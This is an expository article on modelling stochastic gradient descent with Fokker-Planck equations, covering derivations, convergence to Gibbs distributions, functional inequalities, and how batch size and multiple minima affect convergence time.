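# Fokker-Planck equations for training dynamics: how fast stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary distribution

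## How SGD leads to an equation for the distribution of the parameters

Most algorithms used to train neural networks are variations on stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Training adjusts the network's parameters, a long list of numbers that form a vector w, to reduce the loss L(w), which is the average error on a set of training examples. At each step, SGD picks a few examples at random, computes the direction in which the error on them falls fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance that way. Because the examples are chosen at random, two runs from the same starting point drift apart. It is therefore natural to predict a probability distribution over parameters, which is narrow at the start of training and changes shape with every step.

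The Fokker-Planck equation governs distributions of this kind. Physicists developed it in the 1910s for particles that a force pushes in one direction while collisions knock them about at random. For SGD, the slope of the loss replaces the force, and the random choice of examples replaces the collisions. We can use the equation to study whether the distribution approaches a fixed final form and how long that takes. Under the simplest assumptions about the noise, the final form is exactly the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where T measures the strength of the noise, and theorems give the speed of the approach. SGD may not fully meet those assumptions, and the derivation of the equation shows where most of them enter.

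### The update and its noise

Let ℓₙ(w) be the loss on the n-th of N training examples, so that L(w) is the average of all the ℓₙ(w). The gradient ∇L(w), the vector of partial derivatives of L, points in the direction of steepest increase. Ordinary gradient descent moves against it, but every step then costs a pass through all N examples. SGD makes do with the average gradient over a batch of B examples:

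wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η gₖ(wₖ), where gₖ(w) is the average of ∇ℓₙ(w) over the examples n in batch k.

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The gradient of a random example equals ∇L(w) on average, so the batch gradient splits into a mean and a remainder:

gₖ(w) = ∇L(w) + ξₖ(w).

The remainder ξₖ is the gradient noise. It has mean zero, and its size and shape depend on how much the gradients of single examples disagree with one another. The noise covariance Σ(w) records that disagreement:

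Σ(w) = average over n of (∇ℓₙ(w) − ∇L(w)) (∇ℓₙ(w) − ∇L(w))ᵀ.

Averaging B independent draws divides the covariance by B, so the noise in one batch gradient has covariance Σ(w)/B. A batch four times as large halves the typical size of the noise.

The factor 1/B holds when the examples in a batch are drawn independently. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) note in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* that it becomes 1/B − 1/N if a batch cannot contain the same example twice. The change is negligible when the batch is a small part of the data. The common practice of shuffling the data and using every example once before repeating any is a larger departure from the standard theory, which assumes independent batches, because it makes successive batches depend on each other. Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023) found in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* that this sampling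 method gives a very different noise distribution and also perturbs the loss landscape on which the parameters effectively move.

*Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2015) gives a simple example with one parameter, w, and two training examples, whose losses are (w − 1)² − 1 and (w + 1)² − 1. The average loss is L(w) = w². The two gradients are 2w − 2 and 2w + 2, so the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability, and Σ = 4 at every w. With B = 1, each step multiplies w by 1 − 2η and then adds or subtracts 2η at random. A run that starts far from zero first moves towards the minimum and then fluctuates around it.

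### Isotropic, anisotropic and position-dependent noise

With more than one parameter, the noise can be larger in some directions than in others. For two parameters, Σ is a symmetric 2×2 matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the noise in each parameter, and its off-diagonal entry is the covariance between the two noise components. Below, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.

The simplest possibility is Σ = (2 0; 0 2) at every w. This noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction) and constant in space. In general, such noise has Σ = βI, where I is the identity matrix and β is a fixed number.

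Noise can also be constant but anisotropic, meaning stronger in some directions than in others. With Σ = (9 0; 0 1), the noise is typically three times as large along the first parameter as along the second. The matrix (5 4; 4 5) describes the same noise rotated by 45 degrees, with variance 9 in the direction where both parameters increase equally and variance 1 in the perpendicular direction.

Finally, Σ can change with w. Leen and Moody showed in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* (1992) that this happens even in linear regression. Suppose the inputs are two independent standard Gaussian numbers, the target is a linear function of them plus random error of variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If the first parameter is off its best value by a and the second is exactly right, Σ is diagonal with entries 1 + 2a² and 1 + a². These entries grow from 1 and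 1 at the best fit to 9 and 5 at a = 2. The noise is therefore isotropic only at the best fit, and elsewhere it is stronger and anisotropic. In other models, the noise can be isotropic at every point and vary only in strength, which is written Σ(w) = β(w)I.

### From single steps to a stochastic differential equation

One SGD step changes w by −η∇L(w) on average, and the covariance of the change is (η²/B)Σ(w). The aim is a process in continuous time that has the same mean and covariance over a short interval. Its source of randomness is Brownian motion Bₜ (the subscript distinguishes it from the batch size B), a continuous random path. The increments of the path over separate intervals are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval. Consider a process W that obeys

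dW = b(W) dt + S(W) dBₜ.

Over a short time η it moves by ηb on average, with covariance ηSSᵀ. Now let one SGD step take up a time η, so that the training time after k steps is t = ηk. The means agree if b = −∇L. The covariances agree if SSᵀ = (η/B)Σ. This gives the stochastic differential equation

dW = −∇L(W) dt + √((η/B)Σ(W)) dBₜ,

in which the root stands for the symmetric matrix whose square is (η/B)Σ(W).

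The learning rate remains under the square root even though rescaling time removes it everywhere else. One unit of training time contains 1/η steps, each of which adds covariance η²Σ/B, for a total of ηΣ/B. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps but quarters the covariance of each, so the covariance added per unit of time halves. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, stress that the small factor is necessary because the fluctuations of SGD shrink with the learning rate.

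The learning rate and the batch size now appear only as the ratio η/B. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that runs with the same ratio should behave alike, as long as the continuous approximation holds. They trained VGG11, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, once with η = 0.001 and B = 128 and once with η = 0.005 and B = 640. The two learning curves were close to each other.

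W approximates the distribution of SGD's parameters. For a small learning rate and a fixed training time, averages over many SGD runs are close to averages over many paths of W. The matching argument does not imply that an individual path of W follows an individual SGD run. In the coin-toss example, SGD jumps by discrete amounts while W moves continuously, and the two have separate sources of randomness.

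### The Fokker-Planck equation

Let p(w,t) be the probability density of W at time t, and define the diffusion matrix D(w) = (η/2B)Σ(w). The easiest way to find how p changes is to follow the average of an arbitrary test function f(w), meaning a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region. Below, ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to the i-th parameter, ∑ denotes a sum, and Σ is still the covariance.

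In a short time dt the value of f changes by

f(W + dW) − f(W) = ∑ᵢ ∂ᵢf dWᵢ + ½ ∑ᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf dWᵢ dWⱼ + smaller terms.

We must keep the second-order term because a Brownian increment has size √dt, so its square has size dt, the same order as the drift.

Next, average over the noise. The increment dWᵢ averages to −∂ᵢL dt, and the product dWᵢ dWⱼ averages to (η/B)Σᵢⱼ dt, which equals 2Dᵢⱼ dt. The 2 cancels the ½. Averaging over the position of W as well, with weight p, gives

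d/dt ∫ f p dw = ∫ ( −∇f·∇L + ∑ᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf ) p dw.

This is already a form of the Fokker-Planck equation. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) defines a solution using the time-integrated version, because it makes sense even when all the probability is at a single point and no density exists.

To reach the usual form, integrate by parts so that the derivatives leave f and act on the other factors. The drift term needs one integration and the diffusion term two. The boundary terms vanish because f is zero far away. What remains is

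∫ f ∂p/∂t dw = ∫ f ( ∇·(p∇L) + ∑ᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ(Dᵢⱼ p) ) dw.

Both sides agree for every test function f, which is possible only if the factors multiplying f are equal:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L) + ∑ᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ(Dᵢⱼ p).

The first term on the right is the drift, which moves probability downhill on the loss, faster where the slope is steeper. With drift alone, all the probability would collect at the points where the slope is zero. The second term is the diffusion, which spreads probability out, most strongly in the directions where the noise is large.

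When the noise varies with position, the diffusion term also moves probability toward regions where the noise is weaker, because D stands inside both derivatives. For example, if the loss is flat but the noise is stronger on the left than on the right, and equally many runs are on each side, more runs will jump from left to right than from right to left.

For the coin-toss example, the equation is ∂p/∂t = ∂(2wp)/∂w + 2η ∂²p/∂w². If every run starts at w = 1, the solution is a Gaussian with mean exp(−2t) and variance η(1 − exp(−4t)), so the mean goes to zero while the variance rises towards η. Li and colleagues checked a slightly refined version of these formulas against 5,000 SGD runs with η = 0.005, and both the mean and the standard deviation agreed well. By their formula, the mean shrinks to the size of the standard deviation after about 264 steps, and after that the random fluctuations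 are larger than the mean.

### Many runs, probability current and stationarity

The distribution p(w,t) describes a very large ensemble of training runs, all using the same network, data and settings but different random batches. It gives the fraction of runs whose parameters are near w at time t. If the starting parameters are random too, p(w,0) is their distribution. A single run supplies only one point at each time. A figure in Heskes and Kappen's *Learning processes in neural networks* (1991) compares the jagged paths of three individual networks with the mean and spread of a large ensemble. One long run can replace the ensemble only once the distribution has stopped changing, and only if the run has had time to visit all the regions that matter.

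Probability moves around under the Fokker-Planck equation, but its total stays at one. The probability current J makes the movement explicit. Its i-th component is

Jᵢ = −p ∂ᵢL − ∑ⱼ ∂ⱼ(Dᵢⱼ p),

and the Fokker-Planck equation becomes ∂p/∂t = −∇·J. The probability inside any region changes only through the net flow across the region's boundary.

A stationary distribution is one that the dynamics leaves unchanged, so ∇·J = 0 everywhere. Individual runs keep moving, but their movements balance. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Either J is zero everywhere, which physicists call detailed balance, or J is nonzero but circulates, so that as much probability enters each region as leaves it. With a single parameter on an unbounded line, J cannot circulate, so it must be zero. In the coin-toss example, the stationary density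 is proportional to exp(−w²/2η), and the downhill flow −2wp exactly cancels the diffusive flow +2wp. This density is also a Gibbs distribution, since w² is the loss and T is 2η. With two or more parameters, J need not be zero and the stationary density need not be a Gibbs distribution.

### Where the equation came from

Researchers applied Fokker-Planck equations to neural network training before the current wave of deep learning. In 1988, Helge Ritter and Klaus Schulten derived one that describes the self-organising map, an early type of neural network, near a local optimum. Radons, Schuster and Werner did the same in 1990 for networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients. In 1991, Heskes and Kappen started from a master equation, which tracks the probability of every possible jump and does not rely on a small-step approximation. Leen and Moody derived the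 Fokker-Planck equation from the discrete update much as above, using a test function and expanding to second order in the learning rate. They already noted that the stationary density is in general not a Gibbs distribution of the loss.

The early papers disagreed on the diffusion term. Radons and colleagues used the mean square of the update, while a group around Hansen used its covariance, which subtracts the square of the average step. In 1994 Heskes, in *On Fokker-Planck approximations of on-line learning processes*, traced the difference to the timing of the steps. If steps come at random moments, the number in a given interval varies, which adds variance wherever the average step is not zero. If they are evenly spaced, the covariance is correct, as in the equation above. Heskes also warned that either equation is strictly valid only over short times or close to a minimum, which would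 exclude many of the global questions researchers wanted to study, including those about stationary distributions.

Interest in the subject revived in 2015, when Li, Tai and E and, independently, Mandt and co-workers proposed the stochastic differential equation as a model of SGD. Both arguments were heuristic at first. Li, Tai and E published a proof under strong smoothness conditions in 2017 and relaxed those conditions the following year. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), Mandt, Hoffman and Blei wanted to use SGD to sample from a chosen distribution with little computation, so they were mainly interested in the stationary state. Jastrzębski and colleagues asked in the same year which minima SGD tends to reach. Some recent papers return to the master equation. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) expands the exact step-by-step recursion and finds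 that it departs from the usual diffusion model at order η². *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) also keeps terms of that order to account for finite steps.

### What convergence to a Gibbs distribution assumes

Papers often state in a sentence that SGD converges to a Gibbs distribution, and sometimes add a rate. The full claim needs six premises.

1. The steps are small. The continuous process stands in for SGD only when η is small compared with the scale on which the loss curves. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) gives an exact case: on a quadratic loss with curvature λ, the stationary variance of SGD exceeds the Gibbs value by a factor 1/(1 − ηλ/2). That is about 5 per cent at ηλ = 0.1 and a doubling at ηλ = 1.

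2. The noise is Gaussian, or close to it. Mandt and colleagues and Jastrzębski and colleagues both appeal to the central limit theorem, by which an average over many examples is roughly Gaussian. Over a fixed training time this matters little, since many small steps add up to something Gaussian anyway, and the proof by Li and colleagues does without it. Over very long times it can matter a good deal. Heskes simulated learning rules that shared the same drift and diffusion but differed in the finer shape of their noise, and their average escape times from a minimum moved further apart as the learning rate fell.

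3. The noise is isotropic, Σ = βI. This cannot be exactly true of a model with at least as many parameters as training examples. The deviations of the N gradients from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most N − 1 directions, as Barbieri and colleagues point out, and in every remaining direction there is no noise at all.

4. The noise is equally strong everywhere, so that β is one number for the whole parameter space. Mandt and colleagues assume a constant Σ too (though not an isotropic one) and justify it by supposing that SGD stays in a small region around a minimum. The Gibbs claim covers the whole space, where that justification is not available. Dai and Zhu (2021), in *On Large Batch Training and Sharp Minima*, write down the equation for a varying β(w) but fix β before they derive a stationary distribution or a rate.

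5. The loss grows at infinity. Otherwise exp(−L/T) may have an infinite integral, and then no Gibbs distribution exists. A penalty on large parameters usually takes care of this. For a rate, growth of the loss alone is not enough, and Dai and Zhu also require the squared slope to outgrow the curvature far from the origin.

6. Training lasts long enough. Jastrzębski and colleagues allow for exponentially long times, and say openly that their assumptions in this case are too restrictive to carry over directly to practical training. A training time t costs t/η steps. The small learning rate that the continuous approximation needs therefore lengthens the wait twice over: each step covers less time, and weaker noise takes longer to carry a run from one minimum to another.

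## One minimum and isotropic noise: where the distribution settles and how fast

Suppose the gradient noise is isotropic and equally strong everywhere, so that Σ = βI. The diffusion matrix is then D = T·I with temperature T = ηβ/(2B), and the Fokker-Planck equation shortens to

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L) + TΔp,

where Δp is the sum of the second derivatives of p with respect to each parameter. The probability current becomes J = −p∇L − T∇p. For this equation an explicit formula gives the stationary distribution of any loss that grows fast enough. The speed of approach depends on the shape of the loss. It is easiest to bound when the loss curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, and so has a single minimum. With several minima, convergence can be exponentially slower.

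### The Gibbs distribution

The candidate is the Gibbs density

p∞(w) = exp(−L(w)/T) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the total probability one. By the chain rule, ∇p∞ = −(1/T) p∞∇L. The diffusive part of the current, −T∇p∞, therefore equals +p∞∇L and cancels the drift part exactly. The current is zero at every point, which is the condition of detailed balance.

The temperature T sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. If the loss at one point is higher than at another by T, the density there is lower by a factor of e, about 2.7. Doubling the batch size halves T, so it squares the ratio of densities between any two points.

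Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, use this equation as a model of SGD and show that p∞ is its only stationary density. Suppose q is also a stationary density, and let r = q/p∞. Multiplying the stationary equation for q by r and integrating by parts gives T∫|∇r|² p∞ dw = 0, so r is constant. Since both densities integrate to 1, r = 1 and q = p∞.

The formula makes sense only if Z is finite. Shi and colleagues call a loss confining if it is smooth, tends to infinity far from the origin, and gives exp(−L/T) a finite integral at every temperature. The loss L(w) = 2 log(1 + w²) meets the first two conditions but not the third, because exp(−L/T) falls off only like |w| to the power −4/T, and its integral is infinite once T reaches 4. If a classifier separates its training data perfectly, scaling up its parameters drives the usual logistic loss to zero,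 so exp(−L/T) approaches 1 in that direction and no Gibbs distribution exists at any temperature. Adding weight decay, a penalty proportional to |w|², makes the integral finite in both cases. For every confining loss, Shi and colleagues prove that p approaches p∞, provided the starting density is not too spread out.

### Free energy and steepest descent

The Gibbs distribution also solves a minimisation problem. Define the free energy of a density p as

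F(p) = ∫ L p dw + T ∫ p log p dw.

The first term is the mean loss. The second is −T times the entropy, which is large when the distribution is spread out. Mean loss alone would be lowest with all the probability at the minimum, and entropy alone would favour unlimited spreading. To find the best compromise, solve the Gibbs formula for the loss, L = −T log p∞ − T log Z, and insert it:

F(p) = T ∫ p log(p/p∞) dw − T log Z.

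The integral on the right is the relative entropy of p with respect to p∞. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p = p∞. The Gibbs distribution is therefore the unique minimiser of the free energy.

Training lowers the free energy continuously. The current can be written as J = −p∇(L + T log p), so probability flows down the slope of the loss and away from crowded regions. Differentiating F and integrating by parts gives

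dF/dt = −∫ |J|²/p dw,

which is negative until the current vanishes.

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved something stronger: the distribution follows the steepest descent of the free energy. "Steepest" needs a measure of distance between distributions, and theirs is the Wasserstein distance. Imagine two large ensembles of training runs, and pair each run in one with a run in the other. The Wasserstein distance W is the root-mean-square distance between partners under the best possible pairing:

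W(p,q)² = minimum of E|X − Y|² over all pairs (X,Y) in which X has density p and Y has density q.

Jordan and colleagues then cut time into steps of length τ. Given the density pₖ₋₁, the next one is the density p that minimises

½ W(pₖ₋₁, p)² + τ F(p).

The first term penalises moving probability, and the second rewards lowering the free energy. If the temperature is zero and all the probability sits at one point, the rule reduces to minimising ½|w − wₖ₋₁|² + τL(w). The solution satisfies wₖ = wₖ₋₁ − τ∇L(wₖ), which is a gradient descent step with the slope taken at the new point. Jordan and colleagues show that every step of the general rule has exactly one solution, and that as τ goes to zero the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker-Planck equation at every time. They assume that L is smooth and nonnegative and that its slope is at most a constant times (L + 1). Z need not be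 finite, so the theorem also covers a flat loss, where F is −T times the entropy and pure diffusion is the fastest way to increase entropy.

The quantity that steepest descent reduces depends on the choice of distance between densities. With the ordinary mean-square difference, pure diffusion is still a steepest descent, but of the integral of ½|∇p|².

### Three ways to measure the distance to stationarity

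A convergence rate always refers to some measure of distance. Besides the Wasserstein distance W(p,p∞), two others are in common use: the chi-square distance

χ²(p) = ∫ (p − p∞)²/p∞ dw

and the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p) = ∫ p log(p/p∞) dw.

Both depend only on the ratio p/p∞, so they are sensitive to places where runs are much more common than under p∞, but not to how far those places are from where p∞ is concentrated. The Wasserstein distance is sensitive to how far away the runs are and insensitive to the ratio.

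Gaussians illustrate the difference. Suppose there is one parameter, p∞ has variance v, and p has the same variance but a mean that is off by a. Then χ² = exp(a²/v) − 1, KL = a²/(2v) and W = a. At an offset of five standard deviations, χ² is about 70 billion while KL is 12.5. Now suppose p has the right mean but a variance s² that is too large. KL remains finite, and W is the difference between the two standard deviations, but χ² is infinite once s² reaches 2v, because p²/p∞ then no longer decays in the tails.

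At the opposite extreme, multiplying the Gibbs density by 1 + ½ sin(kw) adds fine ripples. For large k, χ² stays near 1/8 and KL near 1/16. W shrinks to zero with the wavelength, since no run has to move further than a small part of a ripple.

Each distance bounds a quantity of practical interest. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean loss at time t differs from its final value by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the loss under p∞. Shi and colleagues use a bound of this kind to derive convergence of the loss from convergence of the distribution. A standard comparison in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (Power, 2026) implies that the probability of any event differs from its final value by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the relative entropy. The Wasserstein distance bounds the error in the average of any function whose slope is at most 1.

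χ² is of limited use for SGD because it can easily be infinite. The Gibbs distribution is narrow when T is small, and a random initialisation can easily have more than twice its variance in some direction. The same problem affects the argument of Shi and colleagues for learning rate decay, the practice of training with a large learning rate first and a small one later. They expect the first phase to leave the runs at a small chi-square distance from the Gibbs distribution of the second phase. But if the learning rate falls to half or less, the density ratio grows so quickly in the tails that this distance is infinite. For a quadratic loss, the relative entropy remains finite and is about 0.15 per parameter when the learning rate halves.

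### Deriving the exponential rate

The chi-square distance has the simplest proof of exponential convergence. Let r = p/p∞ be the density ratio, now for the density at time t. Substituting p = r p∞ into the current makes the two terms with ∇L cancel, which leaves J = −T p∞∇r. The Fokker-Planck equation becomes

∂p/∂t = T ∇·(p∞∇r).

Expanding the square in the definition gives χ² = ∫ r² p∞ dw − 1. Since p∞ does not change with time, its derivative is

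dχ²/dt = 2 ∫ r ∂p/∂t dw = 2T ∫ r ∇·(p∞∇r) dw = −2T ∫ |∇r|² p∞ dw,

where the last step is an integration by parts.

This is an exact equation, and it shows that χ² never increases. It does not yet give a rate, because χ² can be large while the right-hand side is tiny. That happens if r has one value in one region and another value in a second, and changes only where p∞ is very small. The Poincaré inequality limits how far this can go. It states that, for every smooth function f,

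∫ |∇f|² p∞ dw ≥ C_P × (variance of f under p∞),

and the Poincaré constant C_P is the largest number for which this is true. The ratio r has mean 1 under p∞, so its variance is exactly χ². Applying the inequality to r gives

dχ²/dt ≤ −2T C_P χ² = −2ρ χ², and therefore χ²(t) ≤ exp(−2ρt) χ²(0),

with the spectral gap ρ = T·C_P. The square root of χ² falls like exp(−ρt), and so does the bound on the error in the mean loss.

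*Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* (Chewi, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the inequality is equivalent to this decay holding for every starting distribution, so no larger ρ could work for all of them. Under the growth condition below, the solution is a sum of modes that each decay at their own rate, and ρ is the slowest of these rates. Convergence is faster if the slowest mode is absent at the start.

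Convergence in chi-square distance implies convergence in KL divergence and Wasserstein distance. *Exponential ergodicity of mirror-Langevin diffusions* (2020) shows that exp(−2ρt) χ²(0) also bounds KL(t) and ½C_P W(t)² from above. The Wasserstein bound comes from the inequality W² ≤ 2χ²/C_P, which holds whenever the Poincaré inequality does. *The Langevin Monte Carlo algorithm in the non-smooth log-concave case* (2021) uses the same inequality in its convergence proof.

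To guarantee a positive C_P, Shi and colleagues assume that |∇L|²/(2T) − ΔL tends to infinity far from the origin for every T, a growth condition much like Dai and Zhu's. They concede that some neural network losses may violate it, but argue that this matters little because real training runs stay in a bounded region. This defence is weak because the theorem's diffusion can go anywhere and its constant depends on the whole loss. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (2022) and its companion, *Global Convergence of SGD For Logistic Loss on Two Layer Neural Nets* (2023), use confinement to establish the Gibbs limit and the growth condition to establish the rate. Dai and Zhu's theorem on batch size also relies on a Poincaré inequality.

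If the inequality fails, convergence can be slower than exponential. The loss 2 log(1 + w²) from above has a Gibbs distribution at T = 1, but its tails are too heavy for the inequality to hold with any positive C_P. For starting distributions with a bounded density ratio, Power's bound for this case decays only as t^(−3/2).

### The log-Sobolev inequality

The same steps work for relative entropy. Its derivative is

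dKL/dt = −T ∫ (|∇r|²/r) p∞ dw,

and the inequality that closes the argument is the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. It requires, for every positive function f with mean 1 under p∞,

∫ (|∇f|²/f) p∞ dw ≥ 2C_L ∫ f log f p∞ dw.

The result is KL(t) ≤ exp(−2T C_L t) KL(0). The excess free energy is T times the relative entropy, so it falls at least this fast.

The log-Sobolev inequality is the stronger of the two. C_L is never larger than C_P, and it can be zero when C_P is positive. One example is the loss L(w) = w for w > 0 with a reflecting wall at zero, which has an exponential Gibbs distribution. Rescaling Power's result for this distribution to temperature T gives C_P = 1/(4T²), but no positive C_L exists. The spectral gap is ρ = 1/(4T), so here doubling the batch size doubles the rate of convergence.

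The stronger log-Sobolev inequality helps when there are many parameters. Suppose a million parameters are independent under p∞ and each starts one standard deviation off its mean. The chi-square distance then starts at exp(1,000,000) − 1 and the relative entropy at 500,000. If C_L = C_P, as for a Gaussian with equal variances, the Poincaré bound guarantees that χ² has fallen to 0.01 only after a time of about 500,000/ρ, while the log-Sobolev bound guarantees the same for the relative entropy after 8.9/ρ. The true time for χ² is 9.2/ρ, so the Poincaré bound is too pessimistic by a factor of more than 50,000. Shi and colleagues stress that ρ does not depend directly on the number of parameters. The starting distance does, and in a bound based on χ² this can matter more than the rate.

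If the process starts from a single point, χ² and KL are both infinite at first. This is usually harmless, because a bound quoted by Power shows that KL is finite at any later time if the slope of the loss does not change too abruptly. For small t the bound is about W(0)²/(4Tt). The log-Sobolev inequality applies from then on.

### Curvature and the Bakry-Émery theorem

So far C_P is only a definition, and for most losses nobody can compute it. The Bakry-Émery theorem gives a lower bound from the curvature. Suppose every eigenvalue of the Hessian ∇²L, the matrix of second derivatives, is at least m > 0 at every w. Then

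C_P ≥ m/T, and therefore ρ = T·C_P ≥ m.

A higher temperature makes the runs diffuse faster, but it also widens the distribution they have to fill by a matching amount, so the temperature cancels. C_L has the same lower bound, m/T.

The proof for C_P, which Shi and colleagues give in full, takes one more derivative. Along the Fokker-Planck equation,

d/dt ∫ |∇r|² p∞ dw = −2 ∫ ( ∇rᵀ ∇²L ∇r + T‖∇²r‖² ) p∞ dw,

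where ‖∇²r‖² is the sum of the squared second derivatives. The second term in brackets is never negative, and the first is at least m|∇r|². So ∫|∇r|² p∞ dw falls at least as fast as exp(−2mt). Since dχ²/dt is −2T times this integral and χ² goes to zero, integrating over all future time shows that χ²(0) is at most T/m times the initial value of ∫|∇r|² p∞ dw. That is the Poincaré inequality with constant m/T, because the starting ratio was arbitrary.

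*On Poincare and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2018) lists two ways to prove all or part of the theorem besides the Bakry-Émery argument. One obtains p∞ by moving the probability of a Gaussian without stretching any distance too much. The other uses the Brascamp-Lieb inequality and proves only the Poincaré part. *Stochastic dynamics and the Polchinski equation* (2023) proves the log-Sobolev part by following the relative entropy along the dynamics.

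Comparing two individual paths shows most clearly why the rate does not depend on T. Suppose one path starts anywhere, a second starts from the Gibbs distribution, and the same Brownian motion drives both. The noise is the same at both positions, so it cancels from their difference. The difference between the two slopes then pulls the paths together at a rate of at least m. The Wasserstein distance to the Gibbs distribution therefore obeys W(t) ≤ exp(−mt) W(0), even when the initial distribution is a single point. Power describes how contraction of this kind also implies a Poincaré inequality.

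The rate ρ can exceed m, as it does for the loss ½mw² + w⁴, whose minimum curvature is m. The proof by Shi and colleagues shows only that ρ is at least m, although they write the two as equal. Applying the Poincaré inequality to a single coordinate shows that ρ is also at most T divided by that coordinate's stationary variance, so a stationary distribution that is wide in some direction takes correspondingly long to reach.

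The premise is very demanding for neural networks. A flat valley or a single saddle point in the loss violates it. Weight decay with penalty (α/2)|w|² adds α to every curvature, but it restores the premise only if α exceeds, in magnitude, the most negative curvature anywhere. A weaker result holds under some violations. If L is the sum of a loss with curvature at least m and a bounded term whose highest and lowest values differ by Δ, a comparison principle described by Power gives ρ ≥ m exp(−Δ/T). This bound does depend on the temperature. With Δ = 0.1 and T = 0.01, the guaranteed rate is 22,000 times smaller than m. The true rate may be much higher, since the bound has to cover terms that create new minima as well as those that add only harmless ripples.

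### A quadratic loss with a fast and a slow direction

For a quadratic loss, all of this can be worked out exactly. Let

L(w) = ½(w₁² + 0.01 w₂²),

with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and let η = 0.1. For concreteness take β = 6.4 and B = 32, which gives T = 0.01.

The two parameters evolve independently. In a direction with curvature λ, runs that start at a have mean a·exp(−λt) and variance (T/λ)(1 − exp(−2λt)) at time t. The final distribution is a Gaussian with variance T/λ, which is 0.01 in the fast direction and 1 in the slow one. Each direction contributes T/2 to the final mean loss, whatever its curvature, so the total is T = 0.01.

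The mean falls by a factor of e in time 1/λ, which is 1 time unit (10 steps) in the fast direction and 100 time units (1,000 steps) in the slow direction. The spectral gap of the whole problem is ρ = 0.01, which equals the bound from the Bakry-Émery theorem. None of these times depends on batch size.

Doubling the batch size to 64 does change the stationary distribution. T falls to 0.005, and both final variances and the final mean loss halve.

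A simulation by Shi and colleagues shows the same behaviour when the learning rate changes. They ran SGD with isotropic Gaussian noise on a quadratic loss with curvatures 0.1 and 0.05, and averaged 10,000 runs at each of two learning rates, η = 0.1 and η = 0.05. Plotted against training time, the mean loss approached its final level at roughly the same exponential rate for both, but that level was higher for the larger learning rate.

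### Batch size and the starting distance

The batch size still has a small effect on the time to reach a given accuracy. By the log-Sobolev bound, with C_L = C_P as in this example, relative entropy is at most ε once

t = (1/2ρ) log(KL(0)/ε).

The rate ρ is 0.01 for every B, but KL(0) measures the distance to a Gibbs distribution that narrows as B grows, so the same starting point is more standard deviations away.

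To put numbers on this, start every run at w₂ = 10 and w₁ = 0. KL(0) is infinite for a point start, but the exact solution gives the time directly. Once the variance has nearly settled, the relative entropy is that of a Gaussian whose mean is off by a·exp(−λt), with a = 10 and λ = 0.01:

KL(t) ≈ (a²λ/2T) exp(−2λt).

Setting this equal to ε and inserting T = ηβ/(2B) gives

t ≈ (1/2λ) log( a²λB/(ηβε) ).

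B appears only inside the logarithm. With ε = 0.01 the results are:

| Batch size | T | Final variance, fast and slow | Steps for the slow mean to fall by a factor e | Steps until KL = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.01 and 1 | 1,000 | 4,259 |
| 64 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.5 | 1,000 | 4,605 |
| 32,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 and 0.001 | 1,000 | 7,712 |

Each doubling of the batch size adds log(2)/(2λ), or about 35 time units, which is 347 steps. A batch a thousand times larger needs less than twice as many steps. Batch size has almost no effect on convergence in Wasserstein distance, which measures the remaining error in absolute terms rather than relative to the width of the target. The slow mean comes within 0.1 of zero after 4,605 steps at every batch size.

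Halving the learning rate instead of doubling the batch gives the same final distribution, because T depends only on η/B. The training time is also the same, 461 units, but each unit now contains 20 steps instead of 10. The run therefore takes 9,210 steps with batches of 32, compared with 4,605 steps with batches of 64. Both runs compute about 295,000 single-example gradients, so the larger batch saves time only if the hardware can compute them in parallel.

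## Several minima: why the time to converge can grow exponentially

The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 has two minima, at w = −1 and w = 1, both with loss zero. A maximum at w = 0, with loss 1/4, separates them. The second derivative is 3w² − 1, so the curvature is 2 at each minimum and −1 at the maximum. Take η = 0.1 as before and let β = 32, so that a batch of 32 gives T = 0.05. The Gibbs distribution then has two equal peaks, one around each minimum.

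Suppose every run starts at w = −1. The loss there is close to a parabola with curvature 2, so a deviation in the mean shrinks by a factor of e in half a time unit, or 5 steps. After a few dozen steps the runs fill the left peak almost perfectly, while the right peak is still nearly empty. A run takes about 6,600 steps on average to reach the right peak, because it first has to climb to a loss of 0.25, which is five times the temperature. In the meantime the distance to the Gibbs distribution barely changes. The chi-square distance stays near 1 and the relative entropy near log 2, or 0.69. The Wasserstein distance stays near 1.4, because half of the runs are two units away from where they should be.

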